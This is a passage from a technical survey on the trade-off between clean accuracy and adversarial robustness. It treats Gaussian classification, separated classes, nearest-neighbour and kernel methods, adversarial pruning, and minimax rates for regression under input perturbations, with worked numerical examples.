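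Soft-thresholding changes the direction of the weights unless all the nonzero coordinates of $\mu$ have the same size. Suppose one feature has mean $2y$ and 10,000 others have mean $0.03y$, all with variance 1, and let $r = 0.05$. The Bayes classifier has an error of 0.016% on clean data and 72% under attack. The most robust rule drops the 10,000 weak features, which raises the clean error to 2.3% and lowers the error under attack to 2.6%. Tsipras and colleagues describe the same conflict, except that the strong feature here is Gaussian.

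An example from Dan and colleagues shows that a classifier can be severely vulnerable to attack without a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They compare two mean vectors of Euclidean length 6, one with all its length in a single coordinate and one spread evenly over $d$ coordinates. Without an attack, the Bayes classifier has an error of about one in a billion in both cases. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $6/\sqrt d$ hardly affects the concentrated mean when $d$ is large, but it cancels the spread-out mean completely and leaves every classifier with an error of at least one half. In both cases the Bayes classifier still minimizes adversarial risk as well as standard risk; a conflict between the two requires features of different strengths.

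### Learning the classifier from a sample

Dan and colleagues also determine how fast an estimator can approach the most robust classifier. They measure the difficulty of a problem by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio $s$, the distance between the two class means relative to the noise after the attack has moved them closer. The lowest adversarial risk is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $s/2$. The minimax excess adversarial risk is of order

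$$e^{-s^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

apart from lower-order terms in the exponent. An efficient estimator attains this rate by estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the sample and substituting them into the formula for $w$.

Setting $r = 0$ gives the rate for clean classification, so both excess risks fall as $1/n$. The attack slows learning only by reducing $s$. If $\|\mu\| = 3$, a Euclidean attack of radius 1 reduces $s$ from 6 to 4, which makes the factor $e^{-s^2/8}$ about 12 times larger. The excess is relative to the most robust classifier, so the rate does not include any clean accuracy that this classifier loses.

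Adversarial training is a different estimator from this plug-in method. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derive the exact limits of its clean and robust accuracy for two Gaussian classes as $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio $n/d$. As in the work on regression, they reduce the high-dimensional training problem to one with a few scalar variables.

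Their results depend on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear rule labels every training point correctly even after the worst shift. With high probability, the data are robustly separable if $n/d$ is below a threshold and not robustly separable if it is above. The threshold depends on the class means, the covariance, the attack radius and the norm.

| Norm of the training attack | Effect on clean accuracy if robustly separable | Effect on clean accuracy if not separable |
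|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | none | improves it |
| $\ell_\infty$ | lowers it | improves it at small radii, lowers it at larger ones |

On separable data, training leads to the direction with the widest Euclidean margin between the classes. $\ell_2$ attacks have no effect on this choice because requiring an extra margin of $r$ lowers every direction's score by the same amount. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which differs between directions, so the best direction can change.

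A single measured curve can therefore mislead. In one of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's examples, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks on two Gaussian classes of equal variance in every direction, clean accuracy falls, rises, then falls again as the training radius increases. Someone who tried only two radii could conclude that adversarial training helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on which two they chose. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi do not establish the best possible trade-off at a fixed ratio $n/d$, so a loss of clean accuracy in their curves may be due to the training method rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

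### When the features share a few underlying causes

Tsipras and colleagues give each weak feature independent noise, but real features are often strongly related. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that 784-pixel images of handwritten digits vary along only about 14 dimensions. They model such data by generating $k$ unobserved Gaussian variables $z$ with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1, and setting the $d$ observed features to $x = \varphi(Wz)$. Here $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function with slope bounded away from zero, applied to each coordinate.

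Let $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ be the smallest nonzero singular value of $W$, which is the least factor by which $W$ stretches a vector. For attacks in an $\ell_q$ norm with $q \ge 2$, Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the conflict vanishes as $d$ grows if

$$\frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/q}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} \;\to\; 0 .$$

Under this condition, the adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier approaches its clean risk. No classifier has an adversarial risk below the lowest clean risk, so the Bayes classifier becomes optimal for both. The same condition is enough in a second model, where each label's probability depends on a weighted sum of the unobserved variables.

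Suppose $\varphi$ is the identity, each row of $W$ has length 1, and all its singular values are equal. Then $\sigma_{\min}(W) = \sqrt{d/k}$, and for Euclidean attacks the condition requires $r$ to be small compared with $\sqrt{d/k}$. A fixed radius therefore becomes harmless as $d/k$ grows. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dimension $d$ cancels and the condition requires $r\sqrt{k}$ to go to zero, so adding features does not help unless the radius $r$ or the number $k$ of underlying variables falls.

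The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues correspond to $k = d$ and $W$ equal to the identity matrix. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$ and $r = 2\eta$, the quantity in the condition equals 6 for every $d$, so it never goes to zero. At the other extreme, suppose $k = 1$ and all 10,000 features are copies of one variable with mean $3y$ and variance 1, so that each feature is strong by itself. The clean accuracy is still 99.87%, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.06 lowers it only to 99.84%.

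The condition concerns signal strength as much as dimension. As $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ grows, the class means move apart in the observed space faster than the attack radius increases, so the attack becomes weak relative to the data and the conflict disappears. If the radius grew in proportion to the distance between the classes, the theorem would no longer apply.

Low-dimensional structure also does not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that the gap between the two risks does not shrink as $d$ grows for a rule that uses only one observed coordinate. For linear rules fitted by adversarial training, with $\varphi$ equal to the identity, they prove that the gap vanishes, even though the training method is not given $W$. That theorem bounds only the difference between the two risks, so it does not guarantee that either is small.

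### A loss of clean accuracy that more data does not remove

Another population conflict arises when features differ in their variances. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies it for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper uses simplified transformers with linear attention. Each network trains on many classification tasks and must then handle new ones without changing its parameters. For a new task, it receives labelled clean examples followed by one input to classify, which an adversary may have moved. Every task has two equally likely Gaussian classes, and all tasks share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but each rotates the data differently.

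Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep network, trained adversarially, approaches the lowest possible adversarial risk on every task as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. A further theorem gives the loss in clean accuracy, measured by excess clean risk, when both numbers are infinite. The excess is zero if there is no attack or if a quantity $\kappa$ equals 1, and it is a positive constant if there is an attack and $\kappa \ge 2$.

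This number is the dimension of the space spanned by the vectors $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \Sigma^2\mu, \dots$, known as a Krylov subspace. Equivalently, it is the number of distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ among the directions in which the class means differ. For independent features, it is the number of different variances among the informative features. A thousand informative features with the same variance give $\kappa = 1$, and two with different variances give $\kappa = 2$. The paper writes $r$ for this number, which is unrelated to the attack radius.

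The reason for the dividing line at $\kappa = 1$ is visible in the optimal weights:

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and increases with the attack radius. Like the ridge penalty in regression, adding $\tau$ to every variance shrinks the weights of low-variance features by the largest factor. If all the relevant variances are equal, it only rescales the weights, and the predictions stay the same.

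Suppose two independent features have means $2y$ and $0.2y$ and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. Both are equally informative on clean data, and the Bayes classifier gives the less variable feature ten times the weight of the other. At a Euclidean attack radius of 0.257, the most robust rule weights them equally. Compared with the Bayes classifier, this rule raises the clean error from 0.23% to 1.43% and lowers the error under attack from 15.8% to 3.4%.

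The constant can also be negligible. If the second feature instead has mean $1.8y$ and standard deviation 0.9, it is just as informative as before and $\kappa$ is still 2, but at a similar radius the clean error rises by only about one in a million. Kumano's theorem proves that a loss exists but gives no lower bound on its size, which depends on how much the variances differ.

Any method that finds the most robust classifier for these data has the same excess clean risk, because the two sets of weights point in different directions, so the loss does not come from the transformer. Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients of some proofs and reports checking all of them. Readers can confirm the trade-off itself by comparing the two formulas, and the formula for the robust weights goes back to earlier work, including that of Dan and colleagues.

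## Classes that do not touch, and classifiers that change slowly between them

Gaussian classes always overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue against an inherent trade-off in image classification on the grounds that the classes are separated. They prove that if inputs with different labels always lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even under an attack of radius $r$. Its clean and adversarial risks are both zero, so the two do not conflict at the population level. The proof is sound apart from a possible tie when the distance is exactly $2r$, but showing that images satisfy its premise is much harder.

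### Building a classifier from distances

Let $\mathcal X^+$ and $\mathcal X^-$ be the sets of possible inputs with each label, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x, S)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $S$. The classifier is the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r},$$

so it predicts the label of the nearer class.

By the triangle inequality, moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any fixed set by at most $t$. The numerator of $f$ then changes by at most $2t$ and $f$ by at most $t/r$, so $f$ has Lipschitz constant $1/r$. A positive input is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so $f \ge 1$ there. An attack of radius $r$ lowers $f$ by at most 1, so it cannot make $f$ negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative class. With more than two classes, the classifier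 again predicts the nearest one.

If the gap is exactly $2r$, $f$ can fall to zero at a point halfway between the classes. An adversary can move inputs from both classes to that point, and any classifier is then wrong about one of them. The guarantee therefore needs a gap strictly larger than $2r$. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) defines separation this way.

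One of their examples has positive inputs between 0 and 0.25 and negative inputs between 0.5 and 1. The gap of 0.25 is enough for $r = 0.1$.

| Clean input | Label | $f$ at the clean input | Worst shifted input | $f$ at the shifted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | + | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | + | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | − | −1.25 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | − | −2.75 | 0.70 | −2.25 |

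The boundary lies at 0.375, so no attack of radius below 0.125 changes the sign of the classifier's output. A threshold at 0.26 would be just as accurate on clean inputs, but an attack of radius 0.1 could defeat it at every positive input above 0.16. A method that optimizes only clean accuracy could therefore select either threshold.

### How far apart labelled images are

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

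| Dataset | Usual attack radius $r$ | Gap needed, $2r$ | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images | Smallest gap within the training set, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

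With the real labels, every gap exceeded $2r$ after Yang and colleagues removed a handful of images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet both contained identical images with different labels, which would have made the smallest gap in each dataset zero. One picture in Restricted ImageNet was labeled once as a cat and once as a dog.

The last column shows that a gap between classes in a sample proves little about the population. Randomly labelled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with different labels are also more than $2r$ apart, even though no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance. This happens because the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and two different pictures nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison to show that real classes lie further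 apart than random groups of images. The smallest gaps support this claim, but the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changes (0.479 with the real CIFAR-10 labels and 0.476 with random ones).

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare, because none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within $2r$ of a differently labelled training image. The true proportion of such images is therefore probably below 0.03%. But this limits only how often new images fall close to the 50,000 training images. The population contains far more images, and some with different labels could be close to each other.

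They also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100.00% accuracy on clean images and 99.99% under attack. This shows that an ordinary network can represent a robust rule for those images, but not that training can find a rule that works on new ones.

### Noisy labels and inputs without gaps

If labels are noisy, both labels can occur at the same input and the classes are no longer separated, but that alone does not make robustness and accuracy conflict. Suppose a random 20% of the labels in the one-dimensional example are flipped. The threshold at 0.375 is then correct 80% of the time, with or without an attack of radius 0.1, and no rule can do better in either case. The argument therefore only requires inputs with different Bayes labels to be more than $2r$ apart.

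A conflict can arise when the Bayes label changes over shorter distances. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe inputs spread evenly over an interval, where the probability of label 1 follows a sine wave of period $r/2$. (The printed formula lets the probability exceed 1; halving the height of the wave corrects this.) The Bayes classifier is right 82% of the time on clean inputs but is never right under attack, because an attacker can move any input to a point where the classifier predicts the wrong label. A classifier that always predicts the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack.

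Separation is also incompatible with the common assumption in minimax theory that inputs fill the unit cube, because regions with different Bayes labels must touch when there are no gaps between inputs. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption, which is why attacks in their setting can raise the lowest attainable risk even when the distribution is known. Attacks do not raise it if the regions are more than $2r$ apart.

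### Smoothness and generalisation in trained networks

If a robust and accurate rule exists, why do trained networks fall short of it? Yang and colleagues compared several training methods, using attacks of ten gradient steps. For each network they estimated a local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output scores per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance within the attack radius, averaged over test images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results from 2020:

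| Training method | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The most robust network was also the smoothest, but smoothness alone does not explain the results. The gradient penalty produced almost the same Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but only half the robust accuracy. In the distance-based proof, a small Lipschitz constant helps only because $|f|$ is also at least 1 on the data. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles its Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction, so the constant has to be compared with the difference between the class scores. Scale also matters in practice. *Improving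 the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes that a network's predicted probabilities have much smaller Lipschitz constants than its raw scores.

Generalisation is a larger part of the problem. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with penalty weight 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

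The SVHN improvement is evidence of a training shortfall, but a gap remained. With dropout, ordinary training still reached 96.7% clean accuracy on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed more than seven points ahead of every robust method. Each result also comes from a single training run. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

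### When the robust rule is more complicated

A robust rule may exist outside the class of rules that a method searches. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs a problem with many features, each of which equals the label (1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. As with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, the sum of enough features almost always has the same sign as the label on clean inputs, but an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, here with $r = 0.5$, can reverse that sign.

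Rounding every feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding them up removes the attack completely, so the resulting rule is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. This rule is not linear. Nakkiran proves that every linear rule for this problem is wrong at least a tenth of the time under attack. Among linear rules with weights of 0 or 1, using more features improves clean accuracy but weakens robustness. Inputs with different Bayes labels are 2 apart, so the trade-off comes from the restriction to linear rules.

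Rounding takes little computation, but a second construction shows that robustness can require far more computation than accuracy. Each input consists of $n$ random bits and one extra number. The label is a complicated function of the bits, and the extra number is $r$ if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, with $r$ below 0.5. Reading the extra number gives perfect clean accuracy. An adversary can erase that number, and a classifier must then compute the label from the bits. For a randomly chosen function, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time does barely better than guessing.

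Yet the classes satisfy Yang and colleagues' condition, because inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit and so lie at least 1 apart. The distance-based classifier exists and is perfectly robust, but using it requires knowing the labels of all $2^n$ bit strings, about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would be more realistic.

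Experiments give some support to the idea that a robust classifier may need a complicated boundary even though its scores change slowly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data in which some coordinates separate the classes by a simple pattern and others by a more complex one. At small attack radii, adversarially trained networks used only the simple coordinates. At larger radii, perfect robustness required both kinds, and adversarial training produced networks that were right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In experiments on image classifiers, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex models tended to resist gradient-based attacks better, but this pattern did not hold for an attack that uses only the model's output scores.

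### Nearest neighbours and kernels

Nearest-neighbour methods approximate the distance-based classifier from a sample. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the majority label among the $k$ training points closest to the input. Under separation and without label noise, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this rule approaches perfect robust accuracy at any radius slightly below $r$, provided $k/n$ goes to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, which holds even for $k = 1$.

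When labels are noisy, however, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that if $k$ stays fixed and $\eta$ is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1, the distance to the nearest change of prediction shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If 10% of labels are wrong, a single neighbour gives a clean accuracy of 82%, and a vote among three neighbours agrees with the Bayes classifier about 97% of the time. But in a large sample, every input has a nearby point where most of the $k$ nearest labels are wrong, and an adversary can move the input there. The clean risk can therefore be low while the adversarial risk approaches 1.

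Wang and colleagues show that the rule becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust if it averages over enough neighbours, with $k$ at least of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 10$, this is about 960 neighbours, up to a constant factor. They consider this too many for practical use and leave open whether such a large $k$ is necessary.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* proves a closely related guarantee when $k$ merely grows faster than $\log n$, and shows that the guarantee can fail when $k$ is of order $\log n$. A rough count in one dimension explains the logarithm. As the input moves, the prediction depends on about $n$ different sets of neighbours, one after another. If each set has a wrong majority with probability about $e^{-ck}$, all of them are likely to have the right majority only if $ne^{-ck}$ is small, which requires $k$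 to exceed $(\log n)/c$. Near the boundary, where $\eta$ is close to one half, $c$ approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of $\log n$ is enough.

This guarantee covers an attack only if the perturbed input is closer to the original input than to any input with the opposite Bayes label. Inputs near the boundary get almost no protection, so an attack of fixed radius can still succeed there.

Kernel classifiers use all the training points but give less weight to distant ones, and their robustness depends on how fast the weights fall. In the one-dimensional example, an adversary can move a positive input from 0.25 to 0.35, which is 0.10 from the nearest positive inputs and 0.15 from the nearest negative ones. With weights $e^{-(u/h)^2}$ at distance $u$ and a bandwidth of $h = 0.05$, a positive point at distance 0.10 counts 148 times as much as a negative point at distance 0.15, and the ratio grows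 as $h$ shrinks. With weights proportional to $1/u^2$, the ratio is 2.25 for every bandwidth, so enough negative points can outweigh the nearer positive ones. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that kernel classifiers approach perfect robust accuracy on separated data if their weights fall faster than any power of the distance and the bandwidth goes to zero.

Even when classes are separated, an accurate method may not be robust. Histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into cells and label each by majority vote, are one such method. In the same example, repeated halving creates a cell from 0.25 to 0.5 that never contains a training point, so it receives the default label, −1. An attack of radius 0.1 then succeeds on all positive inputs above 0.15. If the classes are equally likely, robust accuracy stays at 80% however large the sample, while clean accuracy approaches 100%. The shortfall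 is due entirely to the training method, since a robust rule exists and nearest neighbours learn it.

### Adversarial pruning

When training points with different labels lie close together, they can be separated by deleting some of them. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposes adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest points needed to leave those with different labels at least $2r$ apart. A nearest-neighbour rule or another local method then uses the remaining points as its training set. For example, if one mislabelled point lies among ten correct ones, pruning deletes only the mislabelled point.

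One way to choose the points to delete is to draw a graph linking every pair of differently labelled points that are too close, then remove the fewest points that break all the links. Standard matching algorithms solve this problem efficiently for two classes. It is NP-hard for three or more, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

Experiments on nine two-class datasets tested pruning by measuring the average distance from a test point to the nearest input that changes the prediction. For the one-nearest-neighbour rule, where this distance could be computed exactly, pruning increased it by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7. Adversarial training reduced it on eight of the nine datasets. The average includes only test points that each classifier labels correctly, so it does not show how much pruning reduces clean accuracy.

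Pruning can reduce clean accuracy substantially, because it is designed to minimize adversarial risk rather than clean risk. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, for any distribution, nearest-neighbour rules with $k/n$ going to zero approach the highest possible robust accuracy after pruning, again at a radius slightly below $r$. For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\eta(x) = x$. The Bayes classifier has a threshold of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 75%. At $r = 0.1$, this threshold is also the most robust rule, with a robust accuracy of 64%. At $r = 0.25$, its robust accuracy falls to 44%, below the 50% of a constant prediction. In a large sample, pruning at that radius keeps only points with one label, so clean accuracy drops from 75% to 50%.

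## Regression over smooth functions and the best achievable rates

Regression has no classes of inputs to separate, and the true function may slope everywhere. Accuracy and robustness would conflict in rate if no single estimator attained both the best clean rate and the best adversarial rate over a class of smooth functions. Peng and Yang's results imply that this does not happen for Hölder classes, although accuracy and robustness can still conflict in the constant factors that rates ignore.

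### The largest error under attack

Peng and Yang first solved the problem for the largest error anywhere in the cube, in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024). The risk there is the expected error at the worst input after the worst shift:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x}\;\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\bigl|\hat f(x')-f(x)\bigr| .$$

Suppose first that the statistician knows $f$. When the rule receives $x'$, the original input could be any point within $r$ of it, so the correct answer could be any value that $f$ takes there. The safest prediction is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these values:

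$$f^*(x') = \tfrac12\Bigl[\,\sup_{\|x-x'\|\le r} f(x) \;+ \inf_{\|x-x'\|\le r} f(x)\Bigr].$$

Its error is at most half the gap between them. Let $D_r(f)$ be the largest half-gap over the cube. Every rule has a largest error of at least $D_r(f)$, however much data it uses.

For the cusp $f(x) = \sqrt{|x-1/2|}$ with $r = 0.01$, an adversary can move the input from 0.51 to 0.50, which changes the prediction of the rule $f$ from 0.1 to 0. The midpoint rule's error under attack never exceeds 0.071. On clean inputs, its error reaches 0.05 at the cusp, while $f$ makes no error. When performance is measured by the largest error, there is therefore a small conflict between robustness and standard accuracy at the population level.

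A statistician who does not know $f$ can estimate it by an ordinary method and then apply the midpoint formula to the estimate $\tilde f$. Over any neighbourhood, the maximum and minimum of $\tilde f$ differ from those of $f$ by at most the largest error of $\tilde f$. The adversarial risk of this plug-in estimator is therefore at most the clean risk of $\tilde f$ plus $D_r(f)$. Every estimator's adversarial risk is at least as large as its own clean risk and at least as large as $D_r(f)$, so the minimax rate is the sum of two terms. For the Hölder class it is

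$$\Bigl(\frac{\log n}{n}\Bigr)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)} + r^{\min(1,\beta)} .$$

The logarithm is there because the estimate has to be accurate everywhere and not just on average.

The midpoint step improves only the constant. By the triangle inequality, the unmodified estimate $\tilde f$ has adversarial risk at most its clean risk plus $2D_r(f)$, so taking midpoints can at best halve the attack term. The simulations show a smaller gain. With two inputs, 200 observations and the distance from the centre of the square as the true function, local linear regression had an adversarial risk of 0.0273 and the plug-in estimator 0.0221. Local linear regression with a ridge penalty on each fit had a risk of 0.0271. The penalty flattens each fit but does not limit how much the fits at neighbouring points differ, and an adversary can exploit those differences.

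### The rate for squared error

Squaring the bound on the largest error gives a bound on the adversarial squared error, but with a logarithmic factor that might be avoidable. Peng and Yang removed it in 2025. Under the assumptions set out at the start, and with each prediction scored against $f$ at the original input, they prove that

$$\inf_{\hat f}\,\sup_{f}\, R_A(\hat f) \;\asymp\; r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

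The first term is the square of the most a function in the class can change within radius $r$, and it does not depend on the sample size. The second is Stone's clean rate, which does not depend on the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) finds a rate of the same form for Sobolev spaces, which limit the average size of a function's derivatives rather than their maximum size.

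The lower bound holds if the adversary can shift nearly every input by a distance of order $r$ along one fixed direction. The upper bound holds for every attack of radius at most $r$. An adversary who can alter only one of ten coordinates therefore raises the worst-case risk to the same order as one who can alter all ten by the same Euclidean distance.

The same rate applies to the quantity that TRADES minimises with squared-error loss and a penalty weight of 1. Peng and Yang show that this quantity minus the noise variance lies between $R_A/2$ and $5R_A$.

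### When an attack starts to matter

An attack raises the order of the minimax risk only when the first term exceeds the second. The two are equal at the critical radius,

$$r_{\text{crit}} = n^{-\max(1,\beta)/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The table gives values for $n = 1{,}000$ with all constants set to 1, so they show orders of magnitude only.

| Smoothness $\beta$ | Clean term, $d=1$ | Attack term at $r = 0.1$ | Critical radius, $d=1$ | Critical radius, $d=10$ |
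|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

As $\beta$ increases, the critical radius rises until $\beta = 1$ and then falls. With the best bandwidth for clean data, $h_0 = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, the clean error before squaring is of order $h_0^{\beta}$. For $\beta \le 1$, an attack of radius $r$ changes $f$ by up to order $r^{\beta}$, so it matters once $r$ exceeds $h_0$. The critical radius rises in this range because smoother functions allow a larger bandwidth.

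For $\beta > 1$ the clean error is still of order $h_0^{\beta}$, but an attack can change $f$ by order $r$, because the extra smoothness limits changes in the slope but not the slope itself. The critical radius is then $h_0^{\beta}$. It falls as $\beta$ grows, because the statistician learns $f$ more accurately while the adversary can do as much damage as before. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the critical radius approaches $n^{-1/2}$, about 0.03 in this example.

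The critical radii for $d = 10$ are large because the estimates are already poor without an attack. For $\beta = 1$ the clean term is 0.32, compared with 0.010 in one dimension, so a moderate attack cannot make the estimate much worse. For any fixed radius, the attack term eventually exceeds the clean term as the sample grows. At $r = 0.01$ and $d = 1$ the two terms are equal at about 10,000 observations for $\beta = 1/2$, a million for $\beta = 1$ and 100,000 for $\beta = 2$.

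### Smoothness that differs by direction

The direction of the attack does not affect these rates because the Hölder class imposes the same smoothness condition in every direction. Functions in practice may change more in some directions than in others. For example, a picture of a traffic sign should keep the same label after a small sideways shift, but not after every change of the same size.

The 2024 paper also covers functions with a separate exponent $\beta_j \le 1$ for each coordinate, again for the largest error. The clean term then depends on the harmonic mean of the exponents, while the attack term is the largest of the values $r_j^{\beta_j}$, where $r_j$ measures how far the adversary can move coordinate $j$. Suppose two inputs have exponents 1 and 1/3, whose harmonic mean is 1/2. A shift of 0.01 can change $f$ by order 0.01 along the first coordinate and by order 0.22 along the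 second. If both exponents were 1/2, the clean rate would be the same, but either shift could change $f$ by order 0.1. A defender therefore needs to know which inputs an adversary can alter as well as by how much.

### Why no estimator can beat the rate

The adversarial risk is never below the clean risk, so Stone's theorem gives the clean term in the lower bound. For the attack term, Peng and Yang construct a function that changes by order $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$ within the attack radius over a substantial part of the cube.

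For $\beta \le 1$ the function is a wave along one coordinate, with period $8r$ and height of order $r^{\beta}$. In each period it stays low for a distance of $2r$, rises over the next $2r$, stays high for $2r$ and falls over the last $2r$. For $\beta > 1$ the function rises once, smoothly, from one side of the cube to the other, because such a short wave would have to be much lower to stay in the class. Its slope across the middle is at least a fixed constant, so a shift of $r$ there changes the function by order $r$.

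If an estimate is far from this function on average, its clean error is already of order $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$. If it is close on average, it must reproduce most of the function's rises and falls, so an adversary can move its prediction by that amount. Whatever the correct answer, the worst prediction in a neighbourhood is wrong by at least half the range of predictions there. In both cases the squared error under attack is of order $r^{2\min(1,\beta)}$.

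The second case requires the flat stretches. If the wave had sharp peaks, an estimate could cut them off with almost no increase in average error and leave the adversary a smaller range. A flat peak of width $2r$ contains too much probability to be cut off with so little error. The function $f = 0$, the usual starting point for clean lower bounds, would not work here because an estimate close to it can be flat.

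This argument does not use the sample, so it holds even for a statistician who knows $f$. The attack term therefore comes from the attack itself, not from having to learn $f$. As in the two-point example at $r = 0.6$, error of this kind does not by itself create a trade-off.

### The piecewise polynomial estimator

A small average error is not enough for an estimator to attain the rate, as Peng and Yang showed with an example that has about $e^n$ isolated bad points. Spikes of positive width can have the same effect. Suppose $f = 0$ and the estimate has 50 evenly spaced spikes of height 1, each a millionth wide. The estimate's clean risk is 0.00005, but at $r = 0.01$ an adversary can move every input onto a spike, so the adversarial risk is 1.

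What matters is the worst error within each neighbourhood. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, every estimator satisfies

$$R_A(\hat f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{x'\in A(X)}\bigl|\hat f(x')-f(x')\bigr|^2 \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{x'\in A(X)}\bigl|f(x')-f(X)\bigr|^2 .$$

The last term is the movement of $f$ itself, which is at most of order $r^{2\min(1,\beta)}$ whatever the estimator. The statistician can influence only the first term. Peng and Yang control it with a version of local polynomial regression that makes only a limited number of fits:

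1. Divide the cube into $M^d$ equal cells, with $M$ of order $1/h$, where $h$ is the bandwidth.
2. For each cell, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the training points within distance $h$ of the cell's centre. Its degree must be at least the largest integer strictly below $\beta$.
3. If the points in a window barely determine the polynomial, add a small constant to the diagonal of the least-squares matrix. If there are no points, predict 0.
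4. For a new input, use the polynomial that belongs to its cell.

With $n = 1{,}000$, $d = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, there are ten cells. A polynomial of degree 0 is enough, so the prediction in each cell is an average of about 200 responses (fewer at the two ends). Ordinary local averaging moves the window with the input, so the average changes slightly at almost every point. With fixed cells, an adversary with $r = 0.05$ can only choose between the averages of two neighbouring cells.

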